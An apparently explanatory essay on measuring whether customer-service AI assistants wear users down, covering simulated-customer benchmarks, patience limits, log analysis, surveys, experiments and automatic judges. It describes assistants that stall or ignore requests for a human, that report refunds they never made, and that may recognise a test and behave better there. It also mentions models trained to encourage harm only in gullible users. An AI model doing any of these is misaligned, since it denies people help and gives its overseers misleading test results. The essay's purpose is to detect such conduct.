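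Scores on the original airline tasks are less reliable. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys. GPT-5.5 scores 79.5% on the version without them, according to Princeton's undated entry *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

### What a patient customer conceals

A score of 99.1% on τ²-bench's phone-service problems shows that an assistant can solve them for a customer who never gives up. The benchmark instructs the simulated customer to "continue the conversation until the task is complete". The customer can end the conversation by reporting that the task is done, that a transfer has happened, or that the instructions don't cover the situation. In some tasks the customer expresses "mild frustration" when a fix fails, but still follows the next suggestion. An assistant could therefore ask ten needless questions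 without losing any points.

Researchers have had good reasons to discourage early exits. In an example from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a simulated customer approved a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the assistant could make the change. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes new instructions for τ²-bench that make the customer wait for the outcome. These exits were simulator errors unrelated to patience.

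But some rules would also exclude users who give up. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) accepts a simulated customer as valid only if they remain "genuinely trying to satisfy the assigned task goal". A customer who gives up would seem to fail that requirement. Sierra's newer voice test has a setting for the caller's patience, but it affects when the caller speaks or interrupts, not whether they hang up.

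### Simulated customers and real people

Simulated customers are also easier to deal with in other ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same part. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

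When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer more details and were less likely to blame the assistant when something went wrong. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits improved, but its overall resemblance to those people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. That experiment covered only 50 tasks, so better instructions might still work.

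The same study gives a reason not to rely on the database alone. People judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. Some of this disagreement probably comes from faulty tasks, but a company should still have people read a sample of the results.

In a second comparison, reported in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the assistant the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate on the shop's tasks ranged from 67% to 76% depending on the simulator. They then gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the assistant's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%.

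The difference was larger for some groups of tasks. On tasks where the assistant had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. On those where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, although part of that gap may be chance, since five failed attempts don't prove a task is impossible. The assistant also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), so testing with a single type of simulated customer can miss groups the assistant serves poorly.

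Neither study shows how often real customers would leave. The participants were role-playing, and Seshadri and colleagues asked theirs to complete every request.

### Customers who lose patience

Other researchers have made simulated customers more difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) has customers who insult the assistant, threaten legal action or tell it to hurry up. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional behaviour across ten kinds of service. Angry customers are useful for testing whether an assistant stays on task, but testing whether it wears customers down requires simulated customers who can stop writing.

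Several tests do put a limit on patience:

| Test | How patience runs out | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| *One Battle After Another* (2025) | It falls by one after each failure in a row and returns to the maximum after a success | The conversation ends |
| *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) | Each question uses some up, and a rejected proposal uses more | The assistant has to act on what it already knows |
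| *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) | The user answers a random number of questions, about two-thirds of the maximum on average | The user asks for the result |

Only the first of these limits ends the conversation, and none of the three tests is about customer service.

Allowing a simulated user to leave may not be enough, because a language model playing a customer may rarely give up unless something forces it to. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of a medical chatbot, simulated patients could stop before the limit of ten turns, and the chatbot could pass them to a clinician. *SIM-UT* reports that patients who stopped early mostly did so because they were satisfied.

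### A test for wearing down

These pieces can be combined into a test that measures wearing down directly:

1. **Write the problems.** Give each simulated customer a goal, some private facts and a definition of success that software can check. Include problems that only a human can solve, such as the locked SIM card.
2. **Set a patience limit.** Give each customer a number of points and subtract some for each message from the assistant. A useful question might cost 1 point, a repeated question or failed fix 2, and ignoring a request for a human 3.
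3. **Make the customer leave.** When the points run out, software ends the conversation, so the decision doesn't depend on the language model. A customer who starts with 6 points and gets a useful question, a failed fix and an ignored request leaves after three messages.
4. **Vary how firmly the customer asks for a human.** With the same problem and the same patience, one customer never asks, another asks once and accepts an offer of more help, and a third asks in every message. This matters because an assistant may give up on a transfer too easily. In an example from *SIM-UT*, the chatbot correctly flagged an emergency, then withdrew the warning when the patient played down the symptom.
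5. **Record the results separately.** Count resolutions, abandonments and transfers, and the number of turns before each. Also count the turns between the first request for a human and the transfer.
6. **Set simulator errors aside.** In one case in *MIMESIS* (2026), the model playing the user refused its role on all 672 turns, and every assistant got a score of zero. A careless count could record such failures as abandonment.

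Simulated customers who give up should leave without complaining. If the company also runs these conversations through its normal reporting software, it can see how many of the abandoned ones its dashboard counts as resolved.

### Two assistants with the same containment rate

In this invented example, a company tests two assistants on the same 200 simulated customers.

| Invented example, 200 conversations per assistant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
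|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the assistant | 120 | 90 |
| Abandoned | 20 | 50 |
| Transferred to a human | 60 | 60 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 70% |
| Resolution by the assistant | 60% | 45% |
| Abandonment rate | 10% | 25% |
| People helped, if human agents solve 90% of transfers | 174 | 144 |

The assistants would have the same containment rate, although A helps 30 more people. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in abandonment. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 8 to 22 points.

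B could just be worse at solving problems, so the company needs to compare the assistants on problems that only a human can solve. Suppose 60 customers have such problems. A transfers 55 of them and loses 5, while B transfers 30 and loses 30. B's other 30 transfers are customers whose problems an assistant could have solved. The two assistants transfer the same number of people overall, but B loses half of those who needed a human. If most of those 30 left after asking for a human, B is wearing people down.

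### Are the patience limits arbitrary?

The choice of limit can determine which assistant wins. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* sets its main patience parameter "heuristically", and the point penalties in step 2 are guesses too. But testing without a limit means assuming that users never run out of patience, which is surely less realistic than a rough guess.

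Reporting results for a range of limits shows how much the choice matters. If A loses fewer customers than B whether they have 4, 8 or 16 points, the company doesn't need to know the true figure. If the order changes, it at least knows what to find out. Suppose assistant C solves 60% of problems and always takes three turns, while D solves 80% but always takes seven. Let s₃ and s₇ be the shares of customers who will stay for at least three and seven turns. If patience is unrelated to the type of problem, then

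C's resolution rate = 0.6 × s₃

D's resolution rate = 0.8 × s₇

D is better only if s₇ is more than 75% of s₃, so the company has to find out whether more than three-quarters of the people who stay for three turns would stay for seven. If customers had unlimited patience, D would always be better.

The company can estimate those shares from its own conversations, although, as in chat queues, it will often know only a lower limit on a customer's patience. It also needs a sample in which people have confirmed what happened, so that it can tell which silent customers gave up.

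The company can then check the simulated customers against real ones. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends two methods. The first is to replay a real conversation up to some point, let the simulator write the customer's next message, and compare it with what the customer wrote. The second is to simulate whole conversations, which reveals more problems but can't show whether the simulated customer or the assistant caused them. To check patience, the company would test whether simulated customers leave at about the same points as real ones. Even a good match may not carry over to a new assistant, because people probably stay longer when they feel they are making progress.

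### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant might also behave differently if it can tell that a customer is simulated. Simulated customers are unusually polite and thorough, so they may be easy to spot. The assistant could then transfer them promptly but keep delaying real people, even if nobody designed it to. The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to make a similar distinction, encouraging harmful behaviour only in gullible users.

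A company can make its test harder to recognise by using real customers' opening messages, with personal details removed, and sending them through the normal channel. In *SIM-UT*, for example, the simulated patients wrote to the chatbot's WhatsApp number. The company can also compare the test with its logs. If the assistant transfers simulated customers after one request but real ones after four, the test result doesn't describe how it treats real people. An assistant that recognises a test would probably behave better in it, so the possibility of recognition is mainly a reason to doubt good results.

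Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. To measure how much the assistant wears people down, the company would have to let them leave early without losing pay. Otherwise they might be almost as patient as the simulated customers.

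## Finding worn-down users in conversation logs

Simulated customers can show that an assistant is capable of wearing people down, but measuring how often it does so requires records of real customers. The table lists five tests from weakest to strongest. The weakest needs only the conversation log. The stronger ones need other records, customers' own answers or an experiment, and they rule out more of the innocent explanations.

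| Test | Data needed | Pattern that suggests wearing down | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of leaving at each turn | Conversation logs | People leave more often just after the assistant refuses or ignores a request for a human | They had harder problems, or left to phone instead |
| Repeat contacts | Customer records linked across chat, phone and email | "Contained" customers soon get in touch about the same problem | The problem was solved but came back |
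| Task completion | Refund, billing or booking records | People who are owed a refund never get it | They changed their minds |
| Follow-up survey | A way to reach a random sample of people who left silently | Many say the problem isn't solved | They disliked a correct answer |
| Random access to a human | Customers assigned at random to an easier route, and a record of who was helped | The easier route raises the share of people helped | Humans solve problems that the assistant can't, even for patient customers |

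### Leaving after a refused request

For each of the assistant's messages, a company can work out what share of the people still in the conversation leave without writing again:

rate of leaving at turn t = people who leave silently after the assistant's message t ÷ people still there when it arrives

The calculation includes a transferred customer up to the transfer, because the company knows only that this customer was willing to stay at least that long. The same is true when measuring patience in a chat queue.

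In an invented example, 560 people are still with the assistant at turn 4. Sixty of them have just asked for a human and got another question instead, and 24 of those leave (40%). Of the other 500, 75 leave (15%). Dividing 40% by 15% gives about 2.7, roughly what statisticians call a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means a factor has no effect, according to *Coordinating Collaborative Chat in Massive Open Online Courses* (2017), which studied whether joining group chats was linked to students dropping out of an online course. The paper also warns that such results are only correlations, so a high ratio is a reason to run an experiment.

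The 60 people may have asked for a human because their problems were hard, and hard problems also make people leave. The company can partly account for this by comparing people with the same type of problem and the same number of failed answers. A sudden change in how many people leave would be better evidence. If the company adds a question before every transfer and more people start leaving at exactly that point, harder problems are an unlikely cause.

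Logs also show only when the messages stop. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used 36 donated chat histories to model when students stopped using ChatGPT. The model fitted the data well, but every history ended when the student donated it, so a student who kept using ChatGPT afterwards still counted as having stopped. A support log has a similar gap when a customer closes the chat and calls instead.

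### Linking repeat contacts

To find those phone calls, the company has to match records by customer, because a conversation's ID number doesn't carry over to another channel. A contributor to evidueMaker's thread on Intercom's forum described how to do this:

1. Export the conversations that the assistant recorded as resolved, with each customer's email address or account number and the time.
2. Export the contacts from every other channel.
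3. Put email addresses and phone numbers into one format so that they match.
4. Flag customers who got in touch on another channel within 72 hours, then repeat the search for seven days.
5. Read a sample of the flagged contacts and separate old problems from new ones.

A company also needs a baseline for the result, because repeat contacts can be common even when humans handle most chats. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 customer service chats at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba in August 2024. Humans handled the great majority, yet after 43% of the chats the customer contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days.

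In the study, a randomly chosen group of workers supervised an AI assistant that took over some of their simpler chats. It finished 3,874 chats without a human stepping in. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats that humans handled, but they were no more likely to get in touch again. The researchers conclude that customers probably disliked how the AI communicated, and that it solved problems about as often as humans did. This is plausible, but the results would be the same if the AI had helped fewer people and more of those it didn't help had given up. Customers rated only 17% of all the chats in the study, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

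The results were worse when the assistant kept going until software detected that the customer was frustrated and transferred the chat to a human. Ratings of these 954 chats were 0.93 points lower than those of similar chats handled by humans, and the rate of repeat contact was 6 percentage points higher. Late transfers may have caused some of this, but the frustrated customers may also have had harder problems.

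### People who give up for good

As under New York City's proposed rule, a more tiring assistant can look better on this measure, because repeat contacts depend on two things:

repeat contacts from unhelped customers = customers not helped × share of them who try again

Suppose one assistant fails 100 customers and 60% of them try again, producing 60 repeat contacts. Another fails 200 but tires them out so much that only 25% try again, producing 50. Judged by repeat contacts, the second assistant looks better, although it fails twice as many people. A company therefore can't treat a fall in repeat contacts as an improvement unless it knows that people haven't become less willing to return.

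Gartner (2026) reported that only 27% of the customers it surveyed would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. A company that counted only returns to its chatbot could therefore miss most of the people it had failed. Some of those it missed will phone, which the linked records would show, but others will ask an outside AI tool or give up.

The 27% figure measures intent, so it can't be used to estimate how many people return. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot for their latest problem if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used one.

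### Total demand at Commonwealth Bank

Linking records shows what happened to the customers who used the assistant. A company that wants to cut staff also needs to know whether the total work for humans has fallen.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told a union it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer phone line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union's members said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

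In August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. It told Information Age, an Australian technology news site, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the employees. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* adds that managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. The union complained that the bank would not share its call figures, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

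Both sides could have been right. In an invented example, a bank's staff answer 50,000 calls a week. A voice bot then handles 2,000 calls a week, but the total rises to 53,000, so staff answer 51,000, which is 1,000 more than before. The bot's report still shows 2,000 calls that staff didn't have to take.

The case shows why a company should count contacts on every channel before it treats contained calls as saved work. Dividing the total by the number of customers would keep growth in the customer base from looking like a failure of the bot. The case doesn't show that customers gave up, because calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, and anyone who called again because the bot had failed was still trying to get help.

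### Whether the refund or booking happened

For some requests, the company's records show whether the customer got what they wanted. Another contributor to evidueMaker's thread warned that a customer can leave happy after Fin promises a refund, even if the refund never goes through. They suggested comparing these conversations with the billing records and flagging any in which the assistant said it had acted but the record didn't change.

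Searching for broken promises misses people who gave up before the assistant promised anything. To include them, the company can start with everyone who is owed a refund according to its records. Suppose 1,000 such customers get in touch each month. Before the company installs an assistant, 900 get their money within 30 days, and afterwards only 780 do. The additional 120 people without refunds count as failures even if they never complained or came back. Some may have decided to keep the product, and others' refunds may just be late, but the company can check for both.

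*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) shows how poorly impressions of a conversation can match its outcome. The Amazon researchers asked three people to rate 150 conversations between AI assistants and simulated customers, mostly by how satisfying each conversation seemed. Of the conversations the raters considered satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating was essentially useless as evidence of success. One conversation that stopped in the middle of the task still scored 4.6 out of 7.

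The raters were outsiders reading transcripts, and real customers who later found no refund in their accounts would presumably be less satisfied. Some of the recorded failures may also be benchmark errors, since people in the study by Zhou and colleagues disagreed with many of τ-bench's scores. Still, a pleasant conversation is weak evidence that the customer's request was carried out.

Software companies have started to sell assistants on this basis. *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* (Nicole, 2026) quotes a Zoom executive who said that many customers used to measure only containment, but that discussions were turning to whether the assistant completed the caller's task. But records don't always show whether a task was completed. For example, no record changes when an assistant explains how to connect headphones, so the company has to ask the customer whether it worked.

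### Asking people who left silently

In an invented example, 20% of users confirm that the assistant solved their problem, 50% leave silently and 30% go to a human agent. The assistant resolved 20% of conversations if nobody who left silently had their problem solved, and 70% if all of them did, and nothing in the log narrows this range.

The company then surveys 400 randomly chosen people who left silently. Of these, 160 reply, and 96 say that the assistant helped them. That is 60% of the replies, so if the people who replied are typical, the assistant resolved

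20% + 50% × 60% = 50%

But the 240 people who didn't reply may be different. The most worn-down customers may ignore yet another message from the company, in which case the true figure is lower than 50%. Satisfied customers may also have no reason to reply, which would make it higher. Without assuming anything about the 240:

lowest possible rate = 20% + 50% × (96 ÷ 400) = 32%

highest possible rate = 20% + 50% × (336 ÷ 400) = 62%

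The range is 30 points wide because users left silently in half of all conversations and 60% of the people surveyed didn't reply. Surveying 4,000 people wouldn't narrow it if 60% still didn't reply. With a response rate of 17%, the share of chats that Alibaba customers rated, the range would be about 42 points wide.

Following up with some of the people who didn't reply is more useful. Suppose the company picks 60 of the 240 at random, phones them over several days and reaches 48, of whom 18 say they were helped. Anywhere from none to all of the 12 it couldn't reach may also have been helped, so the assistant helped between 18 and 30 of the 60, or 30% to 50%.

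| What the company has (invented example) | Share of conversations the assistant resolved |
|---|---|
| The log | 20% to 70% |
| The survey, if the people who replied are typical | 50% |
| The survey, with any answer possible from the others | 32% to 62% |
| The survey and the phone calls | 41% to 47% |

The small samples add about four points of uncertainty at each end of the last range, but that range is still far more informative than the log.

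Other records can narrow the range of possible success rates without a survey or a guess about the users they don't cover. If 7% of all users leave silently and then return with the same problem, counting them as failures lowers the upper limit from 70% to 63%. If records show that the assistant completed the task for another 10% who left silently, counting them as successes raises the lower limit from 20% to 30%.

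The survey should ask whether the problem is solved and what solved it, because some people will have found the answer elsewhere. It should go out late enough for customers to have tried the instructions or received the refund.

### Giving some customers an easier route

An A/B test removes most of the remaining doubt. The company could give a random half of its customers a button for reaching a human, visible from the first message, and keep the current design for the other half. It would then compare the two groups in full, including people who never press the button.

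| Invented example, 2,000 customers per group | Current design | Button visible |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred to a human | 20% | 30% |
| Containment rate | 80% | 70% |
| Problem solved within a week | 68% | 74% |

The difference in solved problems is six points, with a 95% confidence interval of about three to nine. If the button helps only by getting people to a human, every ten extra transfers lead to six more solved problems. At Moncus's median of $13.50 per contact, each additional solved problem costs the company $22.50. On a dashboard with only the containment rate, the button would look like a ten-point loss.

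This result would show that the current design denies people help, but not that it wears them down. Some of the extra problems may belong to patient customers who would otherwise have accepted a wrong answer. To isolate the effect of hassle, the company could transfer one random group at the first request and make another ask three times, as Vonage's imaginary pizza shop does. If fewer problems get solved in the second group, having to ask repeatedly is keeping people from getting help.

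A small experiment can make the easier route to a human look better than it would be if everyone had it, because a few extra transfers hardly lengthen the queue. It could also miss that the easier route may make customers more willing to use the assistant. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human. The company could therefore also check which group is more willing to use the assistant next time.

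No published experiment described here randomly gave customers easier access to a human. Airbnb came close when it checked that a new assistant hadn't made access harder. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, report that the company randomly assigned 1,346 users to the new version and 1,328 to the old one. Replies that sent a user to a human on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of turns, and replies that offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%.

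Those figures alone would be worrying, but the rate of actual transfers barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The researchers take this as evidence that the new version was not keeping people from human agents. Comparing replies with actual transfers is a sensible check that other companies could copy, but it is imprecise with so few users. If the rate is a share of users, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 2.5 percentage points to a rise of almost 2.

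### What automatic judges can infer from silence

Surveys and experiments cover only some customers, so companies also use automatic judges. These are language models that read a transcript, apply written criteria and return a label such as "resolved". They work best when the user reacts to the answer in the next message.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use used a classifier to check the user's next message for signs of satisfaction and label each exchange good, bad or unknown. By July 2025, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. But the last answer in a conversation has no next message, so the ratio covers only answers that people replied to. A person who reads a useless answer and leaves adds nothing to the bad count.

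Even when there is a next message, people can disagree about what it means. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, human reviewers labelled 149 conversations to check the classifiers. Their agreement on the quality of the exchanges was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Newer studies compare judges' scores with what users reported. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 assistant replies that 90 people rated while planning things such as trips and recipes. Ordinary AI judges' scores correlated only weakly with the users' ratings (0.11 to 0.16). A judge that also had the same user's earlier ratings and conversations reached 0.37, but a support assistant will rarely have such a history for a customer who writes twice a year.

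Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' messages. Users had reported being dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases, which is also what random guessing would score on the researchers' measure, where a perfect score is 100%. The best methods scored up to 15 points higher than guessing. Comparing a message with the user's previous one seemed to help, so a change in tone may be a better sign of dissatisfaction than the tone of a single message.

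Automatic judges do better on questions that the transcript can answer. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), a judge agreed with people 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Bodhwani and colleagues found that judges also need the right evidence. Overall, 40% of the conversations had failed. Among those that a judge accepted after seeing the customer's goal and the assistant's actions, 20% had failed. When a judge saw only the messages and rated how the conversation felt, 33% of those it considered satisfying had failed.

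Even if the user never writes again, a judge can check whether the assistant answered the question, repeated itself or ignored a request for a human. With access to company records, it can also check whether the answer was correct. Like Zendesk's evaluation, it can't determine whether the advice worked or why the person left. A user who had asked for a human twice was probably not satisfied, and one who got the opening hours probably was, but the company should record these estimates as probabilities.

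The judge also needs an option for conversations it can't classify. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which infers programmers' satisfaction from their next prompts, includes a "Cannot Judge" label for this purpose. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, has its judge record its confidence. But the study only includes conversations with at least three messages. Someone who asks a question, gets a useless answer and leaves produces only two messages, so a company that copied this rule would exclude some of the people it was looking for.

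Ludwig and Mullainathan recommend combining a language model's labels with a small validation sample, because choosing a different model or prompt can otherwise change the result dramatically. For silent users, the sample should come from people who have said what happened. If a is the share of helped users whom the judge labels as helped, and b is the share of unhelped users whom it wrongly labels as helped, then

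true share helped = (share the judge labels as helped − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose the judge labels 70% of silent users as helped. In the validation sample, it gives that label to 90% of the users who were helped (a) and 50% of those who weren't (b), so the true share of silent users who were helped is (70 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 50%. The correction depends on who answered the survey, and the company has to repeat it when the assistant changes, because a new assistant may write more convincing wrong answers, which would raise b.

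### Numbers to publish beside containment

Some companies already report several measures together. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) gives self-service rates alongside returns, resolutions and customers' scores. An assistant that helps people with overdue loans improved slightly on both self-service and returns, but customers still scored it 23.6 points below expert human agents, a gap that the self-service rate alone would not have shown.

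Reporting three numbers beside the containment rate would be enough to show whether it might include people who gave up. The figures in the table continue the invented example in which 20% of users confirm a resolution.

| Number to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Containment rate | 70% |
| Lowest and highest share of conversations the assistant could have resolved, with the survey's response rate | 32% to 62% (40% replied) |
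| Share of contained conversations followed by a contact about the same problem within seven days, on any channel | 10% |
| Share of people who asked for a human and never reached one | 30% |

A company that has not surveyed anyone can still publish the range from its log, 20% to 70%, so that readers would see how little it knows. The last row should include people who left the queue after a transfer, because they didn't reach a human either. If the company also claims that the assistant has saved staff time, it should report how many contacts human agents handled per 1,000 customers before and after it introduced the assistant.
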